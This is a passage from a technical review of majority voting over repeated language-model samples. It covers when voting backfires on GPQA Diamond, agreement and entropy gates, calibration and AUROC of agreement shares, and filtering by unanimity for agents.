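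Any model that usually fails a test but sometimes answers correctly should have a high backfire rate. Qwen's 64-sample vote is right only 37% of the time. On most of the other questions, the vote has settled, or nearly settled, on a wrong answer, which counts as backfire if a single sample was occasionally right. The backfire rate and voting accuracy add up to 93.5% for Qwen and 97.0% for Llama. Bahuguna treats Qwen as the stronger demonstration because Llama does little better than guessing.

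#### How firm the result is

Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses and published his predictions and thresholds before analysing the other 151. He predicted that voting would backfire on at least a third of the new questions, and it backfired on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. The threshold was easy to pass, since both models had already exceeded it on the first 47 questions, and he discloses that three questions from his exploratory set also ended up among the 151. Both rates are far enough above a third that neither problem undermines the result.

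Chemistry questions had the highest backfire rates, at 66.7% for Qwen and 68.8% for Llama. Physics rates were 50.0% and 67.4%, and biology rates were 36.8% and 42.1%, though there were only 19 biology questions. Bahuguna does not try to explain the differences.

He also found that GPQA Diamond contains the mixture of easy and hard questions that Chen and colleagues describe. Qwen's single-sample accuracy varied between questions 25.5 times as much as it would if all of them were equally hard, and Llama's varied 17.1 times as much. Yet Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 questions stayed within about half a point at every sample count from 1 to 64. Accuracy on such a mixture can rise and then fall only if the gains on easy questions and the losses on hard ones come at different sample counts. For Qwen, they roughly cancelled throughout.

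### Trying to choose when to vote

If voting helps on some questions and hurts on others, one remedy is to vote only where it helps. To see how much this could raise accuracy, Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Accuracy reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, 14 and 17 points above a single sample.

These figures are too optimistic because he used the same samples to choose the budget and to measure the accuracy. When he chose the budget on half of the samples and scored it on the other half, the advantage shrank. He estimates a realistic improvement over a single sample of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama, of which plain voting already provides 3 and 4 points respectively. Even with the best budget for each question, many questions would still be answered wrong most of the time. On a question like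 C, the best budget is one sample, which is right 30% of the time.

#### The agreement gate

Without an answer key, the choice must rely on the samples themselves. Bahuguna's first rule, which he calls a gate, draws eight samples. If at least 75% of them agree, it returns their answer. Otherwise, it votes over 64 samples.

The gate scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always voting over 64 samples. It used an average of 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, so it saved computation without improving accuracy. None of the 22 versions tested, with four or eight initial samples and different thresholds, did meaningfully better.

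The gate's design partly explains this. When six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, so stopping early seldom changes the result. On question C, the first eight samples reach the 75% threshold about 16% of the time, and in 93% of those cases they agree on the wrong answer. The gate then returns that answer, as the full vote probably would have. Avoiding a backfire would require a way to detect that the agreed answer is wrong.

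In Bahuguna's data, agreement gave little help with that.

| Share of samples giving the winning answer | Winner correct, Qwen | Winner correct, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Strong agreement was a somewhat better sign of a correct answer than weak agreement for Qwen, but not for Llama. Bahuguna calls the reason the largest unanswered question in the paper, and points out that the label "overconfidence" does not explain why Llama's most unanimous answers should be less accurate than its least unanimous ones. The most unanimous group had only 35 questions, so chance could account for the difference between 28.6% and 30.4%. Chance less easily explains why accuracy did not rise with agreement.

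#### The entropy gate

The second gate used the model's uncertainty about each token, measured as entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is zero when one token is certain. The gate drew four samples and averaged the entropy over every token in them. If the average was low, it returned the most common of the four answers; otherwise, it returned the most common answer among 64 samples.

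On the 151 questions with the necessary data, Qwen scored 31.8% with the gate, the same as with one sample or with 64. Llama scored 30.5% with the gate, the same as with 64 samples. Bahuguna chose the entropy threshold on these same questions, which should have raised the gate's scores.

The gate failed because it was measuring how predictable the model's prose was. Responses in a later set of Qwen samples averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer. In a subsample of that set, average entropy was 0.2232 over all tokens and 0.2237 without the answer token.

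#### Confidence at the answer itself

The natural correction is to look only at the token that gives the answer. Bahuguna drew 12,672 new samples from Qwen and measured the gap in log-probability between the letter it chose and the next most probable letter. The gap was very large even in samples that disagreed with the majority. On 69 questions held out of all earlier analysis, the typical sample that disagreed had a gap of at least 20.4, which makes the chosen letter over 700 million times as probable as the next one.

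The model's reasoning has apparently already determined its answer by the time it writes the answer letter. Samples differ because their reasoning differs, and the reasoning in each sample makes its final letter nearly certain.

Across the whole benchmark, the gap is slightly informative, since it exceeded 10 in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples of the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to +2.1). He found no sign that the more confident of two conflicting samples is more likely to be right. He did not build a gate from this measure, so a better rule might still make some use of it.

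In an earlier version of the paper, Bahuguna argued that both gates failed because confidence does not track correctness. He withdraws that explanation in the latest version because the entropy gate never measured confidence in the answer. He also withdraws support for his finding that estimating the best budget from a few samples, his version of an idea from Chen and colleagues, beat a simple baseline when it used four or eight samples. When he repeated the analysis with 20 random seeds, the result held for 8 seeds with four samples and 14 with eight, short of the 16 he had required in advance.

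### What two graded samples per question reveal

Choosing one sample budget for a whole set of questions is easier than choosing one for each question, and a small graded test set can help. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) examines how much of the voting curve for two-answer questions can be determined from just two samples per question.

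One sample per question gives the average accuracy, $\mu$, which is not enough to predict the effect of voting. An average of 65% could mean that the model is right 65% of the time on every question, in which case voting helps a great deal. It could also mean that the model is always right on 65% of questions and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting changes nothing.

A second sample helps to tell these cases apart. Let $\nu$ be the fraction of questions on which both samples are right, which estimates the average of $p^2$. A vote over three samples is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, so only the average of $p^3$ is missing. Liu proves that three-vote accuracy must lie between

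$$\nu+\frac{2(\mu-\nu)^2}{1-\mu}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\nu-\frac{2\nu^2}{\mu},$$

and that no narrower range is possible from these two numbers. The range is never wider than 12.5 points.

A three-sample vote is certain to beat a single sample if, when two answers are sampled for each question, pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Voting over three samples can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two answers to the same question differ in correctness, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer has little to gain.

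The mixture with $p=0.9$ and $p=0.4$ has $\mu=0.65$ and $\nu=0.485$, so three-vote accuracy must be between 64.1% and 73.1%. The true value is 66.2%, but two samples per question aren't enough to tell whether voting helps, because the range includes values both above and below the single-sample accuracy of 65%.

The range is far wider for very large votes. By Liu's formula, the same $\mu$ and $\nu$ are compatible with a limit anywhere from 32% to 98%, while the true limit is 50%. The range is this wide because $\mu$ and $\nu$ would be the same if the model were always right on 32% of questions, always wrong on 2%, and right about half the time on the other 66%. The limit would then be 98% if the model leaned slightly towards the right answer on that 66%, and 32% if it leaned slightly the other way.

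*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* proves that, given enough questions, $J$ graded samples per question determine average accuracy for every odd budget up to $J$, but in general not for any larger budget. Predicting accuracy at larger budgets therefore requires an assumption about how difficulty varies across questions. Chen and colleagues make such an assumption when they fit a curve to accuracy at a few budgets and use it to predict accuracy at others. Their predictions were accurate on their data, but if accuracy starts to fall only beyond the largest budget tested, the earlier part of the curve may show no sign of it.

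#### Tests on real models

Liu tested the method on two yes-or-no tasks: QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings with 6,144 examples each, two samples per example were enough to show that a third vote would help.

| Setting (temperature 2) | Minimum gain implied by two samples | Gain measured with a third |
|---|---|---|
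| Llama 3.1-8B, longer QQP pairs | 0.70 points | 3.22 points |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI with varied wording | 0.72 points | 4.65 points |

The minimum is conservative because it allows for every possible pattern of difficulty and for sampling error. At the other extreme, two answers from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 received different grades on only about 0.6% of QNLI examples. From this, Liu could conclude that five samples would add less than half a point, without running a larger vote.

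Some of the gain from voting can just make up for accuracy lost to a higher temperature. On QQP, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 lowered the accuracy of a single sample, while the gain from using five votes rose from −0.06 to +2.57 points. The number of samples can also change which model is more accurate. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama at 0.2 with one sample and 1.04 points ahead with five.

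The test for improvement also applies to questions with many possible answers, because a right answer with more than half of the votes always wins. But a right answer can also win with less than half, so the upper limit no longer holds.

### Smaller gains on stronger models

Voting can raise accuracy by at most the model's error rate, so its benefit shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues found that voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy by 17.9 points on GSM8K but only 1.8 points on simple addition and subtraction problems, where the model was right 91.9% of the time without voting.

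*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports the same effect for two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, 20 samples raised the accuracy of the smaller model, Flash-Lite, by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of the 250 tested. On MATH-500, the larger model, Pro, rose from 98% accuracy with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

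That last gain is only 1.6 points for about 15 times as many tokens, but it removed four fifths of the remaining errors, so whether it is small depends on the use. Three samples achieved most of the gain with a fifth of the tokens that 15 samples used.

Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at around ten samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Loo suggests that extra samples add noise to problems the model already solves reliably, but this can't explain a fall under a plain vote, which becomes more reliable on such problems as samples are added. The fall could come from problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, as in the mixtures above. It could also come from Loo's method, which used a second model to read all the responses and pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. That model may choose less accurately as the amount of text grows. With 250 questions, a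 slight fall could also be due to chance.

The effect of voting is easier to see on harder tests, because near-perfect scores leave little room for change. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 had plenty of room to improve on the competition problems that Hariri and colleagues used, yet voting added less than 3 points. A right answer appeared among the samples but lost the vote on only 16 of the 120 problems, so voting can have backfired on at most about 13% of them, compared with 57% and 66% for the two small models on GPQA Diamond. The tests differ, but a lower share is expected, since a model that is usually right has fewer questions on which voting can hurt or help.

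## Agreement as a measure of confidence

The agreement share measures how often the model gives its most common answer. As the number of samples grows, the share approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, which is 40% on question A, 32% on B and 50% on C. The wrong answer to C already had the highest share in the draws of ten, and more samples only make that ranking more certain.

Agreement can still be a useful measure of confidence if models tend to repeat right answers more consistently than wrong ones. The mathematics of voting doesn't guarantee this, so we can only find out how far it holds by testing real models.

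### What the share estimates

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate two questions that people often treat as one: whether a particular response is right, and how often the model answers the question correctly. For a response that already exists, the ideal confidence score is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. For the model's ability on the question, the ideal score is $p$, the chance that one sample is right. If $c$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, the average squared error of a score $s$ is

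$$\mathbb E\bigl[(s-c)^2\bigr]=(s-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The second term comes from the randomness of sampling, and no single score for the whole question can remove it. On question C, a score of 30% exactly matches the model's ability, but its average squared error against individual responses is still 0.21.

Voting adds a third quantity, the chance that the winning answer is right.

| Question | Limit of the agreement share | Chance that one sample is right | Chance that a very large vote is right |
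|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 32% | 32% | 100% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The most probable answer is at least as probable as the right one, so the limit of the agreement share is never below the chance that one sample is right. The limit equals that chance on A and B and exceeds it by 20 points on C. It greatly underestimates the vote's accuracy on A and B and greatly overestimates it on C.

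### How the share depends on the number of samples

With few samples, the share is also too high on average, because it is measured for whichever answer came out ahead, and that answer has often received extra votes by chance. The fraction of votes for an answer chosen in advance has no such bias. The table gives the average share for the three questions, assuming that the thinly spread answers never repeat.

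| Samples | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 51% | 62% |
| 5 | 48% | 45% | 58% |
| 10 | 42% | 41% | 54% |
| 100 | 40% | 34% | 50% |
| Limit | 40% | 32% | 50% |

The bias lasts longest on B, where two answers are almost equally likely and either can lead by chance. With ten samples, the average shares on A and B are almost the same, although their limits differ by 8 points.

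Any one share is also imprecise. For an answer chosen in advance, the usual 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, where $p$ is now that answer's probability. Yang and colleagues use the same formula to plan how they measure success rates. When the probability is near one half, the margin is 31 percentage points either way with ten samples and 10 points with 96.

Because of these effects, what a fixed threshold accepts depends on the number of samples. One such rule accepts the winning answer when at least half of the samples agree on it. With two samples, it accepts every vote. With five, it accepts 37% of votes on question A and 66% on question C. With 100, it accepts under 3% of votes on A and 54% on C, so it rejects the right answer to A almost every time but still accepts the wrong answer to C about half the time.

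The chance that all $K$ samples agree is $\sum_a p(a)^K$, which falls as $K$ grows. On question C, it is 34% for two samples, 15% for three and 3% for five. When all the samples agree, they agree on the wrong answer 74%, 82% and 93% of the time respectively. Five matching answers are better evidence than two of which answer the model is most likely to give, but on C that answer is wrong.

### Ranking, calibration and selective answering

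Researchers judge a confidence score in two main ways. The first is by how well it ranks answers, which AUROC measures. Across a set of questions, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%.

The second is *calibration*. A score is well calibrated if answers with a score of 70% are right about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between accuracy and score, weighted by the size $n_b$ of each group:

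$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{average score}_b\bigr|.$$

Scores can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If a model is right on 90% of questions and every answer has a score of 90%, calibration is perfect but AUROC is 50%. Halving every score in a different, well-ranked set ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged.

*Selective answering* returns an answer only when the score passes a threshold. It is measured by the fraction of questions answered and the accuracy on those questions. (Papers on this subject call the fraction answered "coverage", which is unrelated to pass@K.) On a set of A, B and C, a very large vote gets two right. A threshold of 35% removes B and lowers accuracy to one half. A threshold of 45% leaves only C, and accuracy falls to zero.

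Poor calibration is the easier fault to correct. A common method, Platt scaling, uses questions with known answers to fit a smooth rising curve that converts raw scores into probabilities. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, applied it to models that answer questions about medical images. The 7B and 8B models also stated their confidence as a number, and Platt scaling cut the calibration error of those stated scores on open-ended questions from 41.9 points to 4.2. But a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot change AUROC or put the answer to A above the answer to C.

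The correction also has to match the model. Althoubi trained a score that combined agreement with five other signals, such as token probabilities and response length, on one family of models, then applied it to another. Ranking remained mostly reliable, with AUROC between 81% and 86% in five of six transfers, but calibration did not. In the worst case that Althoubi describes, a score trained on Google's Gemma 3 models had a calibration error of 34 points on the Olmo 3 models, compared with 10 for a score trained on Olmo 3 itself. The same must be true of sampling budgets, because a 60% share from five samples and a 60% share from 50 are different evidence.

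### Does agreement become less informative with more samples?

Agreement could in principle become worse at ranking answers as the number of samples grows. On a set of A, B and C, AUROC is 50% with one sample, because every share is 100%. With very many samples, it falls to 0%, because the one wrong answer has the highest share. This happens when the model's most common wrong answers have larger shares than its most common right ones. If the right ones have larger shares, as they usually do in the experiments below, AUROC rises above 50%.

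Del and colleagues measured how well agreement ranked answers as the number of samples grew from two to eight. They tested three reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks in mathematics, other STEM subjects and the humanities. The ranking improved with every increase in the number of samples.

| Average AUROC of the agreement share | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
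|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 tasks) | 70.6% | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Other STEM subjects (8 tasks) | 66.6% | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Humanities (6 tasks) | 63.3% | 69.3% | 71.3% |

Part of the rise comes only from extra samples making the share less coarse, which breaks ties. With two samples, the share is either 50% or 100%, so most pairs of answers tie. AUROC is then one half plus half the difference between how often right answers and wrong answers come with agreement. An AUROC of 70.6% means that the two samples agreed 41 percentage points more often when the answer was right.

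The mathematics average calls for some caution because one of its three tasks is a set of only 60 AIME problems, and gpt-oss-20b's vote was right on about 98% of them. The model's AUROC on that task therefore depends on roughly one wrong answer. Without AIME, the mathematics average with eight samples is 74.2%, slightly below the figure for the other STEM subjects.

#### Larger budgets

Byun and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from models with up to 8 billion parameters, and simulated smaller votes from those answers. AUROC rose steadily and calibration error fell as the number of samples grew, but both changed little after 10 to 20 samples.

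The simulation could hardly have shown a decline, however. It kept each question's winning answer fixed and drew only the number of votes for it, so the vote share from a smaller sample was just the full-sample share with random noise added. Noise makes a good score worse at ranking answers. The simulation also leaves out the share's upward bias when there are few samples. Byun and colleagues describe the share as unbiased, but that is true only for an answer chosen in advance. The simulation does support the plateau, since removing the remaining noise gains very little once there are 20 samples.

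The evidence suggests that agreement becomes a better signal of confidence as the number of samples grows, but the improvement levels off. Neither experiment tests reasoning models with large budgets, so the signal could still decline in that setting.

#### Confidence that stays too high

Poor calibration is a separate problem, and more samples do not fix it. Byun and colleagues tested eight models on 2,012 questions about medical images, with 20 samples per question. Every model's average share exceeded its accuracy, by 19 to 34 points, and larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. The table shows two of the eight models.

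| Model and type of question | Accuracy | Average share | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, yes or no | 76.6% | 98.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, open-ended | 52.5% | 92.5% | 64.3% |
| InternVL3-8B, yes or no | 78.2% | 91.0% | 66.3% |
| InternVL3-8B, open-ended | 53.7% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

For all eight models, the open-ended questions had the larger calibration error and also the higher AUROC. Someone who looked only at calibration would conclude that agreement is less useful on open-ended questions, while someone who wanted to rank the answers would conclude the opposite. (The open-ended results depend on a second model, which decided which answers meant the same thing.)

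In the most extreme case, Qwen3-VL-32B had an average share of 100.0% on one dataset's yes-or-no questions, with an accuracy of 80.3% and an AUROC of 50.0%. If a model answers each question the same way every time, agreement cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of the number of samples.

Better ranking then requires a different kind of information. Byun and colleagues measured whether an answer depends on the image by altering the image and comparing the outputs. Adding this measure to Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement share raised its AUROC on open-ended questions from 64.3% to 75.0%.

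### Adding the model's stated confidence

The model's own confidence estimate is another source of extra information, and it takes less compute. Del and colleagues asked the models to give a confidence score with each answer, then averaged the scores from the samples that gave the winning answer. Their combined score is the unweighted average of this mean confidence and the share of samples that gave the winning answer.

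| Average AUROC | Mathematics | Other STEM subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Both, 2 samples | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| Both, 8 samples | 88.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

In each subject area, combining both signals from two samples ranked answers better than using either signal alone from eight. This saves a lot of computation when a single response can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The advantage in mathematics again depends heavily on the small AIME set. Without it, the combined score from two samples has an AUROC of 81.6%, barely above the 81.2% for stated confidence from eight.

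With two samples, agreement sorts the answers into only two groups, so stated confidence can help by ordering the answers within each group. The weight given to each signal made little difference, as long as both had some. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals ranked answers more similarly as the number of samples grew, which is consistent with the smaller gains from combining them with more samples.

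On law questions, however, agreement was the better signal, with an AUROC of 66.8% at eight samples, against 59.4% for stated confidence. The quality of stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. In mathematics, six ways of asking for a score gave average AUROCs between 67.6% and 73.8%.

Other experiments make the advantage look less general. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 100 questions that language-model agents had to research. Across the three models tested, agreement between five runs had an AUROC of 65% to 74%, while stated confidence had 48% to 55%, and combining them did not help. The agents stated their confidence in response to a separate request after each run, whereas Del and colleagues' models gave it along with the answer. The models and tasks also differed, so it is hard to say which difference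 matters. The case for adding stated confidence is strongest for reasoning models with very few samples.

Adding more signals does not reliably help either. Althoubi's combination of six signals, trained on MATH-500, improved on agreement alone by about one point of AUROC when the results included MATH-500, but the average gain was zero on the four tests not used in training.

#### Ranking questions and choosing answers

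A signal that identifies the questions a model is likely to get right may not help choose between two answers to the same question. Althoubi tested this by giving more confident samples more weight in the vote, with eight samples per question. Of the 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five tests, none was significantly better than a plain count after correction for multiple comparisons. Even before that correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

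Weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. This is consistent with Bahuguna's experiments on GPQA Diamond, where the more confident of two conflicting samples was no more likely to be right than the other.

### High agreement on difficult questions

The average AUROC across many tasks can hide how poorly agreement predicts correctness on the hardest ones. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course had collected the answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Each vote used 50 samples at a temperature of 1.0.

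Ding reports rank correlations between the agreement share and whether the vote was right, where 0 means no relationship. The models were in three groups, so GPT-4.1 mini appears several times.

| Model | Correlation on AIME | Correlation on GPQA | GPQA votes with at least 80% agreement | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano (group 1) | 0.47 | 0.21 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (group 1) | 0.59 | 0.30 | 67% | 43% |
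| GPT-4.1 mini (group 2) | 0.55 | 0.26 | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason (group 2) | 0.58 | 0.38 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (group 3) | 0.52 | 0.35 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 (group 3) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 77% | 48% |

These correlations look lower than they are in terms of AUROC, because a rank correlation with a yes-or-no outcome cannot reach 1. If a fraction $m$ of the votes are right and no shares tie, the correlation $\rho$ satisfies

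$$\rho=\sqrt{12\,m(1-m)}\,\left(\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\right).$$

Ties lower the AUROC for a given correlation. GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.20 on GPQA therefore corresponds to an AUROC of at most about 62%, and GPT-4.1 mini's correlation of 0.59 on AIME to at most about 87%.

Agreement was least useful for GPT-4.1, the model whose sampled answers agreed most. On GPQA, its majority answer received an average of 89% of the samples and was right 48% of the time. Among the votes with at least 80% agreement, 48% were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). Accepting only those votes would have raised accuracy from 48% to 52% but left 23% of the votes unused. For GPT-4.1 mini with instructions to reason step by step, the same threshold would have raised accuracy from 58% to 72%.

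This also undermines the idea of passing doubtful questions to a larger model. Ding simulated a system that did this whenever agreement was low. Its accuracy on GPQA peaked at 36%, below the 40% from using GPT-4.1 mini for every question, because the largest model was no more accurate on the questions it received.

#### Why the two tests differ

The correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every row of the table. Guessing explains part of this gap. On a four-option test like GPQA, a model that guesses is still right a quarter of the time, and nothing in its output distinguishes the correct guesses from the wrong ones.

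Althoubi turns this into an upper limit on AUROC. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction $\kappa$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, where a guess is right with probability $g$. Its accuracy is then $a=\kappa+(1-\kappa)g$. The best possible score puts every known answer above every guess, and can only order lucky and unlucky guesses at random. This gives

$$\text{AUROC}\le\frac{\kappa}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-\kappa)g}{a}.$$

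Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on GPQA Diamond. If 25% of guesses are right ($g=25\%$), it answered about 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Even an ideal confidence measure can't separate lucky guesses from wrong ones, so the AUROC can't exceed 73.5%. The model's agreement share had an AUROC of 60.5%, which is poor, but less so when compared with this limit than with 100%. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so lucky guesses are rare and the limit is close to 100%.

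#### How much weight the figures can bear

Ding's participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used or when. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with one prompt, known model versions and 20 samples. GPT-4.1 again had a higher average share than GPT-4.1 mini (89% against 82%), though both were 48% accurate. The differences in correlation and calibration were too small to be reliable with so few questions. The main study always used 50 samples, so it cannot show whether agreement would have been more or less informative with a different number.

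A further check used three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten answers each to 48 GPQA questions.

| Model | Rank correlation (95% confidence interval) | Wrong when at least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.57) | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.90) | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 (0.19 to 0.67) | 36% |

Opus, the largest of the three, had an average share of 94%, but its vote was right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for Sonnet. That resembles the result for GPT-4.1. However, the 5-point gap is only two or three questions, the intervals for Sonnet and Opus overlap, and Ding could not control the temperature.

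The accuracies are surprisingly low. In Del and colleagues' experiments, the small open model gpt-oss-20b answered 70% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly with eight samples. Ding notes that some of the questions appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer every time is counted as confidently mistaken, so the measured error rates at high agreement may be too high. The low correlation on GPQA is still hard to dismiss because it appears across three model sizes and many prompts.

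### Agents: better for filtering than for voting

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine. Mehta tested four models as agents on the same 200 questions from HotpotQA. Each agent attempted every question ten times, and at each step it could search for documents, open one or give its final answer.

Mehta then took an ordinary vote over three runs and also applied a rule that returned an answer only if all three runs agreed, or all five in a stricter version. The figures in brackets are the fraction of questions answered.

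| Model | One run | Vote over three | All three agree | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% (53.8%) | 88.7% (44.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% (61.8%) | 88.4% (55.4%) |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% (55.2%) | 90.2% (48.1%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% (64.7%) | 74.3% (58.4%) |

Voting added at most 2 points. Requiring all three runs to agree added 6 to 14 points for three of the models and about 1 point for Gemini. With five runs instead of three, fewer questions got unanimous answers, and accuracy on those questions was slightly higher.

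The gains from voting and filtering are not directly comparable, because the vote answers every question and the filter answers only the easier ones. For the three models that benefited, the filter also rejected about 28% to 32% of all questions because the three runs were not unanimous, even though a vote would have answered them correctly. Filtering makes sense if a wrong answer would do serious harm and someone else can handle the rejected questions. Otherwise voting is the better choice, because it gets more questions right.

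Mehta suggests that voting helps agents little because one bad early search can send a whole run in the wrong direction. The benchmark may partly explain this too, since Loo found that taking 20 samples from a model that was not working as an agent gained only 0.4 points on HotpotQA.

Mehta also uses Hoeffding's inequality, the tool behind the earlier bound on voting, to bound the share's distance from its limit. With 95% probability, the share from three runs should be within 78 percentage points of its limit, and the share from 20 runs within 30. The three-run bound rules out almost nothing. The proof also treats the winning answer as chosen in advance, so it doesn't account for the upward bias of small votes. The case for filtering with three runs is therefore purely empirical, and it holds for only some models.

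Agreement between the steps an agent takes in different runs also gives some indication of whether its answer is correct. When Gemini used at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 41.2% when it used four or more. Much of this difference reflects how hard the questions are. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the relationship weakened for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude.

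The filter fails most clearly with Gemini. Based on the figures in the table, its three runs agreed on a wrong answer on about 17% of all questions, compared with about 7% for each of the other models. Gemini's runs still varied more than Claude's, with an average of 3.2 different action sequences per question against 2.3, and they often took different routes to the same wrong answer.

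## Why wrong answers agree with one another

"Correlated errors" can mean three things. A model can have a *preference* for one wrong answer, so that each sample is likely to give it. Samples can show *dependence*, matching more often than the model's preferences alone would produce. And different models can *share errors*, giving the same wrong answer to the same question. Drawing samples more independently removes dependence but doesn't change a preference, and adding a second model helps only if that model doesn't share the error.

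### A preference needs no dependence

On question C, the main wrong answer makes up five sevenths of all wrong answers, so two wrong samples both give it 51% of the time, even though no sample influences another. This independence makes the vote settle so reliably on that answer.

Dependence can arise when samples share something that varies from one vote to the next, such as a prompt. Suppose many people put the necklace problem to a model, half using a prompt that produces the answer 120 in 80% of samples and half using one that produces 720 in 80% of samples. Each person sees about 80% agreement. But someone who pools all the answers finds 40% for each, and would expect the winner of a 50-sample vote to get only about 45%. The extra agreement looks like dependence in the pooled data, but within each person's vote it comes from the model's preference under that prompt.

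When the prompt and settings stay fixed, there is little sign of dependence. Bay and Yearick's test on MATH-500 found almost none between runs.

### How much agreement a preference can reproduce

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, measures how much of the agreement in wrong votes comes from preferences alone. It reanalyses the GPT-4.1 answers from Ding's audit, in which each run was a vote over 50 samples. The agreement index is

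$$\Gamma=\frac{\text{average agreement share of runs with a wrong winner}}{(1-p)/(C-1)},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of a single sample and $C$ is the number of possible answers (on AIME, the average number of different answers in a run). The denominator is the share that each wrong answer would get if errors were evenly spread. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, it is 17.5% and the index is 4.94, so the winner of a wrong run had about 87% of the samples on average.

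The researchers then simulated what independent samples would do:

1. Set aside one run with a wrong winner.
2. Use the other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model is right and how it divides its wrong answers.
3. Simulate votes by drawing independent samples with those probabilities, and keep the votes with a wrong winner.
4. Divide the average agreement share of the simulated votes by that of the real ones.

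The denominator of the index cancels in the last step. The result is the percentage of the observed agreement that a fixed preference reproduces.

| Model and test | Accuracy of one sample | Agreement reproduced (95% confidence interval) | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 47.4% | 91.5% (87.9% to 94.8%) | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA | 49.2% | 80.6% (77.1% to 83.4%) | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini told to reason, GPQA | 55.0% | 92.7% (87.4% to 97.4%) | 2.4 |
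| GPT-4.1 nano, GPQA | 38.5% | 90.2% (86.4% to 93.8%) | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 12.3% | 68.7% (64.0% to 73.3%) | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, AIME | 26.0% | 58.6% (55.4% to 60.5%) | 6.8 |
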